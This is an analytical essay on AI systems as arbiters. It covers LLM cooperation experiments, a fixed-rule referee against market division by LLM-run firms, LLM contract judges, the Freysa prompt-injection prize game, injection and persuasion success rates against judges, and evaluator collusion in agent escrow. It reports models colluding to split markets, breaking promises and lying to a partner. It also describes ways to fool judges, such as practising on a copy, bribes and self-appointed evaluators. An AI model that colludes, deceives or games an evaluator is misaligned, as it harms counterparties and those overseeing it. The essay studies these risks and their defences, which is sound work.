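In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing its own strategy alone. Tewolde and colleagues prove that if another outcome would be better for every player, mediators, contracts, repeated play and reputation each let rational players reach it. No player has a reason to deviate at any stage of the game. Repeated play and reputation need a high enough chance of another round, and reputation also needs detailed records, including how each player's past partners had behaved.

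For repeated play, the proof uses players who cooperate until someone defects and then defect forever. In the prisoner's dilemma, a defector gains 1 point immediately and loses 1 point in every later round. If the chance of another round is always δ, the expected number of later rounds is δ/(1 − δ), so cooperation can last if δ is at least 0.5. The experiment used δ = 0.8, which gives four later rounds on average.

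The theorem still allows universal defection, which remains an equilibrium under all four mechanisms. If everyone expects everyone else to defect and to reject any contract, no player can improve the outcome alone. Finding out which outcome language models will reach therefore requires an experiment.

### What the models achieved

The researchers used six models, counting Gemini 3 Flash twice because it played both with and without reasoning. The others were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B. Besides the prisoner's dilemma, they played three games:

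- In a public goods game, three players decide whether to contribute to a shared pool.
- In a trust game, one player invests with another, who may keep the returns.
- In the traveler's dilemma, two sellers gain by undercutting each other.

Almost every combination of models met three times, which produced more than 50,000 decisions. Each model was prompted to maximise its own points. In games with a mediator or a contract, the models designed it themselves. Each model proposed one and voted for as many proposals as it liked, and the winning proposal applied to the game.

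The results below use a scale on which 0% is the payoff when everyone defects and 100% the payoff when everyone cooperates.

| Mechanism | Equal mix of models | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Reputation | 23–32% | Not calculated |
| Repeated play | 59% | 99% |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Contract | 80% | 100% |

Selection here is a 1,000-step simulation in which models that earn more become more common, as they might if users kept switching to the agent that served them best. This drives out the more cooperative models unless there is a mechanism, in which case it drives out the models that fail to use it. GPT-4o reached only 24% under mediation, while Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning reached 87%. GPT-4o sometimes identified delegating as its best move but then chose at random, to "stay unpredictable".

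The poor result for reputation also bears on the choice of arbiter. Tewolde and colleagues note that a reputation system requires all the other players to judge a dispute between two players correctly. In effect, every player becomes an arbiter, and the models did this badly. They cooperated less when they received the fuller histories that the theorem relies on.

The agents' proposals were good but uneven. In the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game, 80–89% of the proposed mediators made delegation stable, meaning no player could gain by withdrawing alone. The rate was about 22% lower in the other two games. In the public goods game, 94% of the proposed contracts made cooperation at least as good as any other move, whatever the other players did, compared with 81% in the prisoner's dilemma. In the trust game, Claude's contracts succeeded 83% of the time, and the other models' contracts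 50–67% of the time. Voting made up for much of this unevenness, because one good proposal was usually enough. In most games, at least one proposal won every player's approval 70–90% of the time.

Contracts also let some players do well at others' expense, and perfect enforcement does not protect an agent that has signed a bad contract. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 114% on the scale, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated, while Claude averaged 56%. In the public goods game, Claude averaged 0.85 points under contracts, below the 1 point that each player gets when everyone defects, though its results varied greatly between repeats.

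### A referee that looks for evidence

Tewolde and colleagues warn that agents can also use such mechanisms to cooperate against everyone else, as in price-fixing. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) built a fixed-rule referee to break up such arrangements. Unlike the software in CoopEval, the referee has to infer from evidence whether anyone has done wrong.

In the simulated market, two firms run by language models sell the same two products. Each round, both decide how much of each product to make, and prices fall as output rises. The firms cannot talk to each other, but they can see past quantities and profits. They can still divide the market if each makes one product and leaves the other to its rival.

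The experiment replicates an earlier one in which each product's price was $100 minus 50 cents for every unit sold, and each firm made one product for $40 a unit and the other for $50. If the firms compete, each product sells for about $63 and each firm earns about $1,444 a round. If each firm makes only the product that costs it less, the price rises to $70 and each earns $1,800.

The referee works as follows:

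1. It publishes a rulebook that lists every status a firm can have, what moves a firm from one status to another, and the penalties.
2. Each round, a program checks the market data against fixed thresholds. It looks for firms that specialise, products that one firm dominates, simultaneous changes in output, and outputs that stay suspiciously similar.
3. If the data cross a threshold, another program applies the penalty in the rulebook. A firm first gets a warning, then fines of 35%, 75% and finally 100% of its profit for the round, with a minimum of $200. As a last resort, the referee suspends it from the market for several rounds.
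4. A firm whose conduct improves can earn credits that reduce its fines and eventually restore its good standing.
5. A permanent log records every step, along with a hash that identifies the rulebook in force.

None of this involves a language model. Anyone with the market data and the rulebook can recalculate a fine, so an operator who secretly favoured one firm would run a considerable risk of being caught. A companion paper, also called *Institutional AI* (2026), adds that the same rules can govern any kind of agent, because the referee relies on public evidence and needs no access to the agent's reasoning.

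A fine deters a firm if the chance of a penalty, d, multiplied by its size, S, is at least as large as the gain from dividing the market:

d × S ≥ gain.

In the example, the gain is $356 a round. A 35% fine on a profit of $1,800 is $630, which deters a firm only if the referee catches at least 56% of violations. A 75% fine is $1,350, which deters a firm if the referee catches at least 26%.

The researchers ran the market 90 times each with the referee, with no rules, and with a written prohibition in the firms' prompts. The prohibition named collusion, market division and restriction of output and mentioned possible monitoring, but no penalty followed a breach. GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash each played against a copy of themselves and against one another.

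| | No rules | Written prohibition | Enforced rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion score, from 0 to 4 | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with strong or severe signs of collusion | 71% | 69% | 24% |
| Runs with severe signs | 50% | 44% | 6% |
| Average total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

The written prohibition made almost no difference on average, and GPT-5 Mini's score rose from 2.93 to 3.60 under it. Enforced rules lowered the score for all three models and all three pairings. The referee took action in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 303 warnings, 427 fines and only 12 suspensions. It refused 244 other suspensions because the firms had not kept up the suspicious conduct for long enough.

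So an unenforced principle did little to restrain these models. But the experiment never used a language model as referee, so it doesn't show whether a fixed rule restrains firms better than a judge would. It also didn't separate the effect of the fines from that of the notices the referee sent the firms every round, which advised them to "diversify across commodities". Some of the improvement may have come from this advice.

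A more serious weakness is that the collusion score depends on specialisation and dominance, two of the things the referee punishes. If each firm in the example above made 30 units of each product, the price would still be $70 and each firm would earn $1,500, more than under competition, but the score would be 0, or "no evidence" of collusion. The referee's check for similar outputs might catch this, but the firms could vary their quantities a little. Total profit fell by 16% under the referee, which suggests that the firms competed more, although fines account for part of the fall. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents may learn to get around fixed thresholds.

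The referee can also punish a firm for something innocent. If a fire destroyed the machine on which one firm made its second product, the firm would have to specialise, and the program would detect only the specialisation. A judge could read the firm's explanation, but firms that had divided the market would soon invent similar explanations.

### One bargain, two ways to apply it

Wyse and colleagues tested a language-model judge in CT-Bench, the board game they used to study contracts. Two players, Red and Blue, start in one corner of a board of 16 squares and try to reach the opposite corner. Players give up one chip of a square's colour to enter it. Red has 14 red chips and 2 green, and Blue has 14 blue and 2 green. A player who arrives scores 20 points plus 5 for each remaining chip, and a player who gets stuck scores nothing. Both players are prompted to care only about their own score.

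The researchers used 80 boards. On 20 of them both players can finish alone, and on 40 only Red can. On the remaining 20, each player needs two chips from the other.

In the main version of the game, players can promise to pay for some of each other's later moves, but they can break these promises. Without a contract, they broke 32% of them on average. Claude Haiku 4.5 broke 1% and Qwen-3-30B broke 94%.

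With a contract, the players first negotiate in ordinary language for up to eight turns. A separate model, Qwen-3-235B, acts as judge under all three types of contract, but its task differs in each.

| Contract | What the players settle | What the judge model does | What the program does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coded chip contract | Which squares each will pay for | Turns the negotiation into a list of squares, which both players must accept | Transfers the chip when a player enters a listed square |
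| Prose chip contract | Which squares each will pay for | Rereads the negotiation at every move and decides whether it covers the square | Transfers the chip if the judge approves |
| Coded points contract | How many points each will give the other for reaching the goal | Turns the negotiation into two amounts, which both players must accept | Transfers the points at the end |

On the boards where each player needed the other, both finished in 61% of games without an enforceable contract. A coded chip contract raised that share to 79%, while a prose contract enforced by a judge lowered it to 46%.

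### Why the prose contracts did worse

As far as Wyse and colleagues could tell, the judge's mistakes were not the main reason. They checked 1,155 moves the judge had approved and found three errors (0.26%). In each case the judge had confused a square with a nearby one that the contract did cover.

This check doesn't cover the opposite mistake, in which the judge refuses a chip that the contract promised. Such a refusal could leave a player stuck with no points, and the researchers don't report how often it happened. Wrong refusals are unlikely to explain the gap, though. In another version of the game, in which players swap chips on the spot, they used almost the same number of contract squares per game under coded terms (2.58) as under prose terms (2.60). Frequent refusals would have lowered the number under prose terms.

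The larger difference was in what the players did after signing. Under both kinds of chip contract, they agreed on about 2.6 squares per game, but together they needed four chips from each other, so they had to arrange the rest during play. Players with coded contracts proposed 3.0 further arrangements per game and accepted 1.4, compared with 1.4 proposed and 0.7 accepted by players with prose contracts. When players declined to trade, they cited the existing contract as a reason 94% of the time under prose and 74% under code.

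Many of them apparently believed the contract already covered what they needed. Wyse and colleagues suggest that prose contracts make models rely too heavily on the agreement. A plausible explanation is that a missing square is easy to notice in a short list but hard to notice in a long negotiation. If so, a judge could avoid much of the harm by writing out the terms before play and asking both sides to confirm them.

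The coded version already does this. The same language model interprets the negotiation in both versions, but in the coded one it does so once, while the players can still correct it, and in the other it does so at every move, when they no longer can. Kaplow distinguishes rules from standards by the same difference in timing. The 79% is therefore a good result for a language model that drafts terms as well as for the program that carries them out.

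Code alone does not explain the improvement either. Across all boards, both players finished in 60% of games without a contract and in 62% with a coded points contract, which rewards a player for helping but does not oblige it to hand over a chip. The coded chip contract directly addressed the promise that players were tempted to break. It raised the share of games in which both finished only from 65% to 71% when players could swap chips on the spot and so had less need to trust each other.

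### Who benefits from an arbiter

The averages conceal large differences between models. These are the shares of games on all boards in which both players finished, with each model playing a copy of itself:

| Model | No contract | Prose chip contract | Coded chip contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-30B | 26% | 29% | 68% |
| GPT-4.1 | 43% | 55% | 76% |
| Qwen-3-235B | 44% | 65% | 80% |
| LLaMA Scout | 71% | 65% | 69% |
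| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 82% | 65% | 86% |
| LLaMA Maverick | 95% | 62% | 94% |

Prose contracts helped the three models that did worst without a contract and hurt the three that did best, though Qwen-3-30B, one of the weaker three, barely improved. Coded contracts helped the weaker models a lot and made little difference to the others. Most models played each board only once, so differences of a few points mean little, but LLaMA Maverick's fall from 95% to 62% with a prose contract is too large to dismiss.

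A smaller experiment paired different models on the boards where each player needed the other's help. GPT-4.1 played with Claude Haiku 4.5 and with Qwen-3-30B. Without a contract, Haiku kept all 81 of its promises and Qwen kept 6 of 133. A player that finishes by the shortest route and pays its own way scores 70 points.

| GPT-4.1's average score when it moved first | No contract | Prose chip contract | Coded chip contract |
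|---|---|---|---|
| Partner that kept its promises (Claude Haiku 4.5) | 69.5 | 54.8 | 60.0 |
| Partner that broke them (Qwen-3-30B) | 0.0 | 22.8 | 54.0 |

With the reliable partner, GPT-4.1 did best with no contract. With the unreliable one, it scored nothing without a contract, and even the prose version raised its score by about 23 points. A and B are strangers, so their position is closer to the second case. For them, the judge in this experiment would be better than no contract, and the program would be better than the judge.

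A stronger party has less reason to accept either arbiter. On the boards where only Red could finish alone, coded chip contracts raised Blue's average score by 68% and left Red's about the same. The models tended to agree on an equal exchange of squares even when Red had the better bargaining position, whereas a shrewder Red would demand more or refuse to sign.

### What the game did not put to the judge

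CT-Bench gives a judge little chance to show its advantages. The players can see the whole board from the start, and nothing on it changes. The judge can decide only whether the bargain covers a particular square, so it cannot award compensation, adjust the terms or consider what the players were trying to achieve.

Suppose a square on Blue's route turned from red to green halfway through the game. A coded contract that promised a red chip for that square would still supply a red chip, which would no longer let Blue make the move. A judge with wider powers could conclude that Red had promised to get Blue across and order Red to supply a green one. Wyse and colleagues expect that coded terms "may not perform as well in more volatile environments".

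One of the published negotiations shows another kind of dispute that neither arbiter could handle. Two copies of GPT-4.1 are playing on a board where neither can finish alone. Blue claims that it could reach the goal without help, and Red accepts this. Blue then obtains an extra green chip on top of the two red ones it needs. A human court can sometimes set aside an agreement that one side obtained through a false statement. The program only carries out the list, and the judge in the prose version would only have checked whether the agreement covered each square.

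The same negotiation shows one advantage of exact terms. Red first offers a red chip for a square that is blue, and later leaves out a red square that Blue has to cross. Blue notices both errors because the proposal lists the squares individually. If they had made a vaguer promise to help each other, they might not have discovered the problem until Blue was stuck.

The six players and the judge are also old models by now, all from 2025, and in the main experiment each model played only against itself. A current model might detect that its prose contract was two squares short and keep trading, which would narrow the gap between 46% and 79%. The coded version would still cost less to run, because it needs the judge only once per game, while the prose version needs it at every move.

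Nobody tried to deceive the judge, either. The prompts gave the players no hint that they might influence the model that would later read their negotiation, although the prose version exposed the judge to prompt injection at every move. Three errors in 1,155 approvals is a good record, but it doesn't show how the judge would perform against players who tried to fool it.

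## Freysa: a language model guarding a prize fund

Freysa, a public game that began on November 22, 2024, had a language model as its arbiter. As Willison (2024) describes in *0xfreysa/agent*, the model could transfer a prize fund to whoever was writing to it, but its instructions were never to do so. Anyone could pay in ether to try to persuade it, and a player who succeeded won the fund and ended the game.

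The fee for a message started at $10 and rose 0.78% with each one sent, up to a limit of $4,500, according to The Block's *Human player outwits Freysa AI agent in $47,000 crypto challenge* (2024). The fee doubled about every 89 messages. The game added 70% of each fee to the fund, so every failure made the next attempt more attractive. The prompt and source code were public, so players could study the exact wording of the rule they had to overcome.

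After 195 people had sent 482 messages, the model transferred the whole fund, $47,316. The winner had changed how the model interpreted its transfer function.

The Block's *'Superior intelligence is no longer exclusive to humans'* reports that players also won the next two rounds, worth $12,920 and $20,843. The second round closely resembled the first. In the third, players had to get the model to say "I love you", and the developers hid the prompt at first, then revealed it over seven days. The model wasn't forbidden to say the phrase, so the round is poor evidence on whether hiding the instructions protects a fund.

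### The program that would have kept the money

A one-line program that rejected every request would have withstood all 482 messages, because it wouldn't have read them. The comparison is fair only because everyone knew in advance that nobody should get the money. In the dataset sale, whether B should be paid depends on the file, and B would never start work if the program always refused to pay.

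Often, though, part of the answer is known in advance, and a program can enforce it. In *APort Vault*, Uchibeke (2026) tested this with 4,371 messages from a public contest, with $6,500 in prizes, in which people tried to cheat a simulated bank's payment agent. He replayed the messages to 14 models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. In one condition, the bank carried out whatever transfer the model requested. In the other, a program first checked each request against fixed rules, such as a list of permitted recipients and a spending limit.

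In the settings that allowed payments to some recipients but not others, the models alone sent money to a forbidden recipient in 140 of 76,842 runs, or 0.18%. With the program in place, this happened in none of the 69,297 runs, and 25,370 of those runs still included a permitted payment. Uchibeke founded the company that develops the program, but he has released the data, and the count depends only on where the money went.

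A list of permitted recipients can't show whether one of them deserved the payment, as Uchibeke acknowledges. For A and B, the list would contain both their accounts, and the dispute is about which of them should get the $10,000.

### One success in 482 attempts

One success in 482 messages is a frequency of about 0.2%. Suppose every message had that chance of working, independently of the others. The chance of at least one success would then be

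1 − 0.998⁴⁸² ≈ 0.62.

So a guard that resists 99.8% of attempts would more likely than not lose the fund within 482 messages. The chance that it has lost the fund passes one half at the 347th message and reaches 95% at about the 1,500th. To keep the risk over 482 messages to 1%, the chance of failure on each message would have to be about 1 in 48,000.

Real attempts are not independent. In Uchibeke's contest, all 140 forbidden transfers came from 24 of 790 sessions, and one session produced 67 of them. A few players had a good chance of success, and most had almost none. Freysa's 0.2% success rate may also be an average over such unequal players, in which case the fund's survival depended less on the number of messages than on when a skilled player arrived.

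The targets differ as well. Security researchers measure how often prompt injection succeeds within a given number of attempts. The figures below come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, from VentureBeat, and from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1. The tests differed, so comparing the rows gives only a rough measure of progress. The last column shows the formula's prediction based on the first attempt.

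| Model | One attempt | Repeated attempts | Prediction if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a screen | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | Almost 100% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 4.8% after 15 | 5.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 1.0% after 15 | About 1.5% |

The formula overstates the danger, probably because some situations are easy to exploit and others are nearly impossible, so repeated attempts help an attacker only in the first kind. In a restricted coding task, all 200 attempts against Opus 4.6 failed. But A and B can't easily tell in advance which kind of situation their contract creates.

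### Hidden instructions and mere argument

Newer models resist hidden instructions much better. In *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), between 25% and 46% of attacks succeeded against GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus acting as judges. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 models. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. By September 2026 the rate for Fable 5.1 was 0.1%, on attacks that the security firm Gray Swan had selected because they worked on many models.

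The choice of model matters a great deal, however. On the same test, most models from other developers failed between 24% and 53% of the time within 15 attempts. Someone who wants a ruling for a few dollars may pick a small model, and on another benchmark, *INFUSE* (2026), failure rates for such models ranged from 8.4% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 41.9% for a preview of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

A low failure rate can also go out of date. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported that Opus 5 failed within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time. Anthropic's later report, which added 670 attacks, gave a rate of 4.8%.

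These tests measure whether a model obeys an instruction it should ignore, but a judge is also supposed to take arguments seriously. *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025) describes how flattery, pity and other appeals unrelated to quality can raise a judge's scores. In *Same Facts, Different Decision*, Wang, Chi and Jiang (2026) isolated the effect of argument more strictly, studying models that return only a probability, a choice or a score. Earlier research had found that hidden instructions steered one of these models, Jev, to the attacker's chosen answer only 1.8% of the time.

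Wang and colleagues had a language model write short comments, labelled as coming from outsiders, that argued for a wrong answer. A second model threw out any comment that added a fact, gave an order or claimed authority. The facts therefore stayed the same, and so did the correct answer. The comments reversed 75 of the 216 decisions (34.7%) that Jev had got right without them. On five other models, they reversed between 47% and 67%. A separate model rechecked the comments behind Jev's 75 reversals and found violations of these rules in ten cases. Excluding those cases lowers Jev's reversal rate to 30.1%.

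The strictly counted rate was about 60% on questions about long stories and about 18% on short yes-or-no questions. The long-story questions are closer to a commercial dispute. On a smaller set of cases, a better writing model raised the rate from 34% to 58%. The experiment didn't include the large models in the table above, which may resist argument better. But Jev's results show that a judge can be nearly immune to hidden instructions and still easy to persuade.

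### Judging without the arguments

Wang and colleagues tried the obvious defence, a warning in the prompt. They told Jev that the comments were unverified opinions and must not change its answer. The warning blocked 41 of the 75 attacks that had succeeded without it, but once the attack could adapt to the warning, its successes fell by only 30%.

The paper's defence asks the model to decide again without the outsiders' comments. If the two answers differ, the second one stands. This blocked every replayed attack, and a cleverer comment can't defeat it because the model makes the final decision without seeing any comments. The defence needs at most one extra query.

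An arbiter could likewise rule on the contract and the file alone, ignoring what A and B say about them. But it would then also ignore a party that had noticed a real mistake, such as the judge reading dates in the wrong order. Wang and colleagues suggest sending such comments through a trusted reviewer, which for A and B means paying a person.

The file is a harder problem, because B wrote it and the judge can't leave out the thing in dispute. The defence fails if an attacker can put text in the record. A program could pass the judge only the columns it needs, such as postcodes and cities, and withhold the customer comments. But if A is also paying for clean comments, something has to read them.

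### Fees, hearings and recorded verdicts

Freysa's fee discouraged guessing. The last message cost $449, so it was worth sending for the prize only if its chance of success was above 449/47,316, or 0.95%. A player with a 0.2% chance would have expected to win only $95, much less than the fee. A player with a better idea still had good reason to pay. In the second round the developers capped the fee at $20, and by the end a 0.15% chance of success was enough to justify sending a message.

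In the dataset sale, a fee makes repeated junk submissions unprofitable if it exceeds q × $10,000. If junk passes 0.2% of the time, that threshold is $20, which an honest supplier would hardly notice. If junk passes 5% of the time, it rises to $500, an eighth of B's profit from honest work. Fees can therefore be low only where the judge already rejects nearly all junk. It also matters who keeps the fees, because an arbiter that earns money from every new attempt has little reason to discourage them. Part of Freysa's fees went towards future rounds.

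The contract could also limit the number of hearings. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) warns that someone who generates many candidates can accumulate a judge's false approvals. But good work also benefits from a second chance. Suppose each hearing passes good data 90% of the time and junk 5% of the time, with independent errors, and B may resubmit after a rejection:

| Hearings allowed | Good data passes | Junk passes | Gap (p − q) |
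|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 5% | 0.85 |
| 2 | 99% | 9.8% | 0.89 |
| 3 | 99.9% | 14.3% | 0.86 |
| 10 | Almost 100% | 40.1% | Just under 0.60 |

One appeal makes the arbiter better, but ten hearings bring the gap just below the 0.6 B needs to have an incentive to do the work honestly. Freysa had no limit on attempts, and anyone could join. A and B's contract can enforce a limit because it identifies the only two parties who may submit anything.

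A recorded verdict, like that of the Airlock's fixed expert, prevents B from getting a second hearing only if the record covers the sale and not just the exact text of the submission.

### Whether to publish the judge

These limits apply only to the official judge, so if B has a copy of the judge, B can practise on it beforehand, as the travel agency could with the hotel expert.

Publishing the judge's model, prompt and settings lets a losing party rerun the case and confirm that the verdict was genuine. It also lets an honest B test its file before delivery and correct whatever the judge would reject. But testing against a language model also reveals the judge's mistakes, whereas testing against a fixed script is harmless as long as the script is right, because the only way to pass is to meet the rule.

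Suppose one in 500 versions of a junk file would pass, and a run on B's own copy of the judge costs 5 cents. B needs 500 runs on average to find one that works, which costs $25, while cleaning the data would cost $6,000. B then submits that version once, and the official judge, which has the same settings, approves it. A $20 fee, a single hearing, a recorded verdict and even a $10,000 deposit make almost no difference, because B never has to risk a rejection. Anthropic points out that repeated attempts on a real system raise the chance of detection, but nobody sees what B does on its own computer.

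Wang and colleagues' attack depended on this kind of practice. It could query the model up to 100 times per case and needed about 14 queries for each success. It also used the model's output probabilities to see which comments were working, so a judge that gave only a verdict would probably be harder to practise on.

One compromise is to keep the judge secret until it has ruled. The operator publishes a hash of the prompt and model name before the parties sign, and reveals both after the verdict. The parties can check the ruling, but neither could have practiced on the exact judge. But they would have to accept a judge they hadn't seen, and an honest B would lose the chance to test its file. The operator would also need a new judge for the next case.

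Another option is to publish a pool of models and draw one at random after B has delivered. This works only if a submission that fools one model usually fails on the others, and the evidence on this conflicts. In Uchibeke's replays of whole conversations, the 73 messages that got past at least one of the 14 models got past 1.8 of them on average, or 13%. If B's junk had a 13% chance with a randomly drawn judge, the gap could be as large as 0.87. But in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, attacks on one open model worked on another between 50% and 63% of the time. The gap would then be at most 0.5, too small to keep B honest. Dziemian and colleagues also found strategies that worked in 21 of their 41 scenarios and on several families of models.

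The prompts in the pool need as much care as the models. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey, cites a benchmark in which the choice of prompt template alone changed a judge's robustness by up to 40 percentage points, so a random draw could select a weak prompt. B would also pay well to know in advance which model to practise on, so whoever makes the draw or keeps the judge secret could sell that information.

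## Paid evaluators in agent escrow and the risk of collusion

Someone who sells the name of the next judge is colluding with whoever buys it, and making the model harder to persuade would not prevent this. The risk is greatest where judging is a paid job, as it is in the Agent Commerce Protocol (ACP) of Virtuals Protocol, a platform on which AI agents sell services to one another. *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security in agentic commerce, divides an ACP transaction into four phases. The agents negotiate and sign their terms, escrow holds the payment and the work, an evaluator agent compares the work with the terms, and the escrow then pays the seller or refunds the buyer.

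*ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for smart contracts on Ethereum, grew out of this protocol. It reduces the arrangement to a client who pays, a provider who does the work, and an evaluator who decides whether to release the money to the provider or refund it to the client. In the dataset sale, A is the client and B is the provider.

### The life of a job

| State | In the dataset sale | What can happen next |
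|---|---|---|
| Open | A has named an evaluator and a deadline, and A and B are settling the price | A pays in $10,000 or cancels |
| Funded | The contract holds the $10,000 and B is cleaning the data | B submits, the evaluator rejects, or the deadline passes |
| Submitted | B has registered a reference to the file, such as its hash | The evaluator approves or rejects, or the deadline passes |
| Completed | B has the $10,000, less any fees | Nothing |
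| Rejected | A has its money back | Nothing |
| Expired | The deadline passed without a verdict, and A has its money back | Nothing |

The contract is a fixed-rule arbiter. It holds the money, checks who is calling it and checks whether the deadline has passed. The evaluator makes all the judgements, and can be a person, an AI agent, another smart contract or even A itself.

The evaluator can only answer yes or no. If it finds 90% of the file good, it can't award 90% of the price under the core standard. It also can't send the file back for correction, because a job can't return from Submitted to Funded. In the public discussion of *ERC-8183*, one participant asked for this option for work that needs only a minor revision. If B discovered the erasure requests halfway through the job, the evaluator could consider what the parties would have wanted, but it would still have to choose between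 full payment and full refund. The verdict is final, since the standard provides "no dispute resolution or arbitration".

A benefits if the evaluator issues no verdict. B gives the contract only a reference to the file, so A may already have the data when the deadline passes and the refund becomes available. An evaluator that wants to help A can therefore do nothing and blame a technical fault, rather than issue a false verdict.

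### How much agents use it

Most jobs seem to be tiny. According to BlockEden.xyz (2026), a blockchain services company, agents had completed 1.77 million jobs through ACP by March 2026 and earned $1.16 million, or about 66 cents a job. Virtuals' measure of activity, "agentic GDP", was $479 million, about 400 times the agents' revenue. RNWY's *Virtuals ACP Agent Rankings*, which uses blockchain transactions, counts more than 3 million jobs and 28,000 participating wallets.

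The number of jobs completed through ACP is poor evidence of how well evaluators judge, because some operators may be hiring their own agents and would then approve their own work. Datawallet's *What is Virtuals Protocol?* reports that in February 2026 Virtuals began distributing up to $1 million a month to agents that sell through ACP. A later post by BlockEden.xyz (2026) raises the possibility that operators fund their own agents to inflate the figures.

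### Four ways to get a false verdict

Mao and colleagues identify four threats from evaluators, and the simplest is a bribe. B saves $6,000 by sending junk, so any bribe below $6,000 leaves B better off than honest work would. An evaluator with a 1% fee earns only $100 from the sale, so B can offer it far more than its fee.

B can avoid the bribe by acting as the evaluator under another name. It then needs no accomplice who might reveal the scheme, and there may be no payment to trace. A contract can check that the provider and the evaluator have different addresses, but people building such systems point out later in the *ERC-8183* discussion that it can't check whether those addresses have different owners. The job would end as Completed and look like a success in B's record.

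If a marketplace picks evaluators from a pool, an attacker can register many identities and wait for one to be chosen. If the marketplace appoints the evaluator in a separate transaction, an attacker who sees that transaction pending can act first and install its own evaluator. ERC-8183 avoids the second problem by fixing the evaluator when A creates the job.

But that lets A choose the evaluator, and A may be dishonest too. If A names itself or a friend, it can take the clean data, reject the work and recover its $10,000. B's only protection is to check the evaluator's address before starting and refuse the job if it doesn't trust the evaluator.

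Mao and colleagues consider collusion against escrow one of their more speculative threats because few published sources directly support it. But the incentives to collude are clear enough to calculate.

### What it costs to keep an evaluator honest

In the 1986 paper *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, the economist Jean Tirole analysed an owner who employs a worker and a supervisor to watch the worker. The supervisor sometimes finds evidence that the worker had an easy task and could have produced more. The worker would pay to keep this hidden. To prevent such a bribe, the owner must pay the supervisor at least as much for revealing the evidence as the worker could offer for silence, after allowing for the cost of arranging a secret payment. The owner can instead reduce what the worker gains from concealment, but this also weakens the worker's incentive to produce.

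The example code published with ERC-8183 rewards the evaluator in the opposite way. It pays the evaluator only for an approval, by deducting a fee from B's payment. An evaluator with a 1% fee therefore has a $100 incentive to approve junk, even if nobody offers a bribe.

A flat fee would remove this bias. Rewarding the evaluator for reporting bad news, as in Tirole's model, would go further. But the supervisor in that model can hide evidence but not invent it, whereas a language model can label any file defective, so the reward would have to depend on something others can check, such as a list of duplicate records. Otherwise, the evaluator would reject good work to collect the reward.

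A marketplace can also require a bond, which the evaluator loses if someone exposes it. Let S be the bond, V the future fees that exposure would cost the evaluator, d the chance of exposure, and G what the evaluator and its accomplice gain together. Collusion pays when

G > d × (S + V).

This is the condition for deterring the two firms in the market experiment, with lost future business added to the fine.

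Suppose B can't clean data at all, so the conspirators gain the full $10,000. Let d be 0.2 and V $20,000. Without a bond, the evaluator expects to lose 0.2 × $20,000 = $4,000, and any bribe between $4,000 and $10,000 leaves both better off. To prevent this, the bond must exceed

10,000 / 0.2 − 20,000 = $30,000,

which is three times the price of the dataset. If B could have done the work honestly, colluding gains it only the $6,000 it saves, and a bond above $10,000 is enough.

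The chance of exposure matters most:

| Chance of exposure | Bond must exceed |
|---|---|
| 5% | $180,000 |
| 10% | $80,000 |
| 20% | $30,000 |
| 40% | $5,000 |
| 50% or more | No bond needed |

The bond must also cover everything the evaluator is judging at the time. An evaluator with ten such sales open could approve junk in all of them and disappear. It would gain $100,000, so the bond would need to be $480,000, or less if the larger fraud were easier to detect.

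Rechecking verdicts raises the chance of exposure, and language models make rechecking cheap. At $5 a judgement, rechecking half of all sales costs $2.50 per sale. If the recheck catches 90% of the false approvals it examines, d is 0.45 and the bond falls to about $2,200.

But a wrong verdict doesn't prove a bribe. Suppose an honest evaluator and the recheck disagree in 4% of cases, and the evaluator loses its bond and future work each time. It would lose about $22,200 in 2% of sales, an average of $444 per sale, for a fee of $100. No honest evaluator would accept those terms. The marketplace would therefore have to wait for a pattern, such as repeated false approvals for the same seller, before penalizing an evaluator, and by then the conspirators may have made enough to leave.

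### Why lost fees may not deter

The $20,000 in future fees is the most doubtful figure in this calculation. An evaluator earning $100 a sale would need 200 more sales to make that much. An evaluator earning 1% of ACP's average of 66 cents a job would need about 3 million jobs, roughly as many as RNWY counted on the whole network.

An exposed evaluator may also come back under a new name. It then loses only the difference between what the old identity would have earned and what the new one will earn. If the new identity can still earn $15,000, V is $5,000 and the bond must exceed $45,000.

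A better reputation doesn't necessarily solve this. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) analyses an agent that can either preserve its reputation or exploit it for profit and start again. A good reputation brings in work, so the agent has more to lose, but it also gives the agent access to more of other people's money.

In their one-period calculation, the agent earns a share f of the money it handles and could take a share θ. Locking up its stake costs it a share a of the stake. If a new identity is free and honest work costs nothing, cheating stops paying once the stake, as a share of the money handled, exceeds

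(θ − f) / (1 − a).

If an agent charges a 5% fee and could steal all the money it handles, it would need to stake about 97% of that money (0.95/0.98) for honesty to earn it as much as cheating. This assumes that locking up the stake costs the agent 2% of the stake, and that a cheat always loses its stake. If cheating might go undetected, the stake has to be larger.

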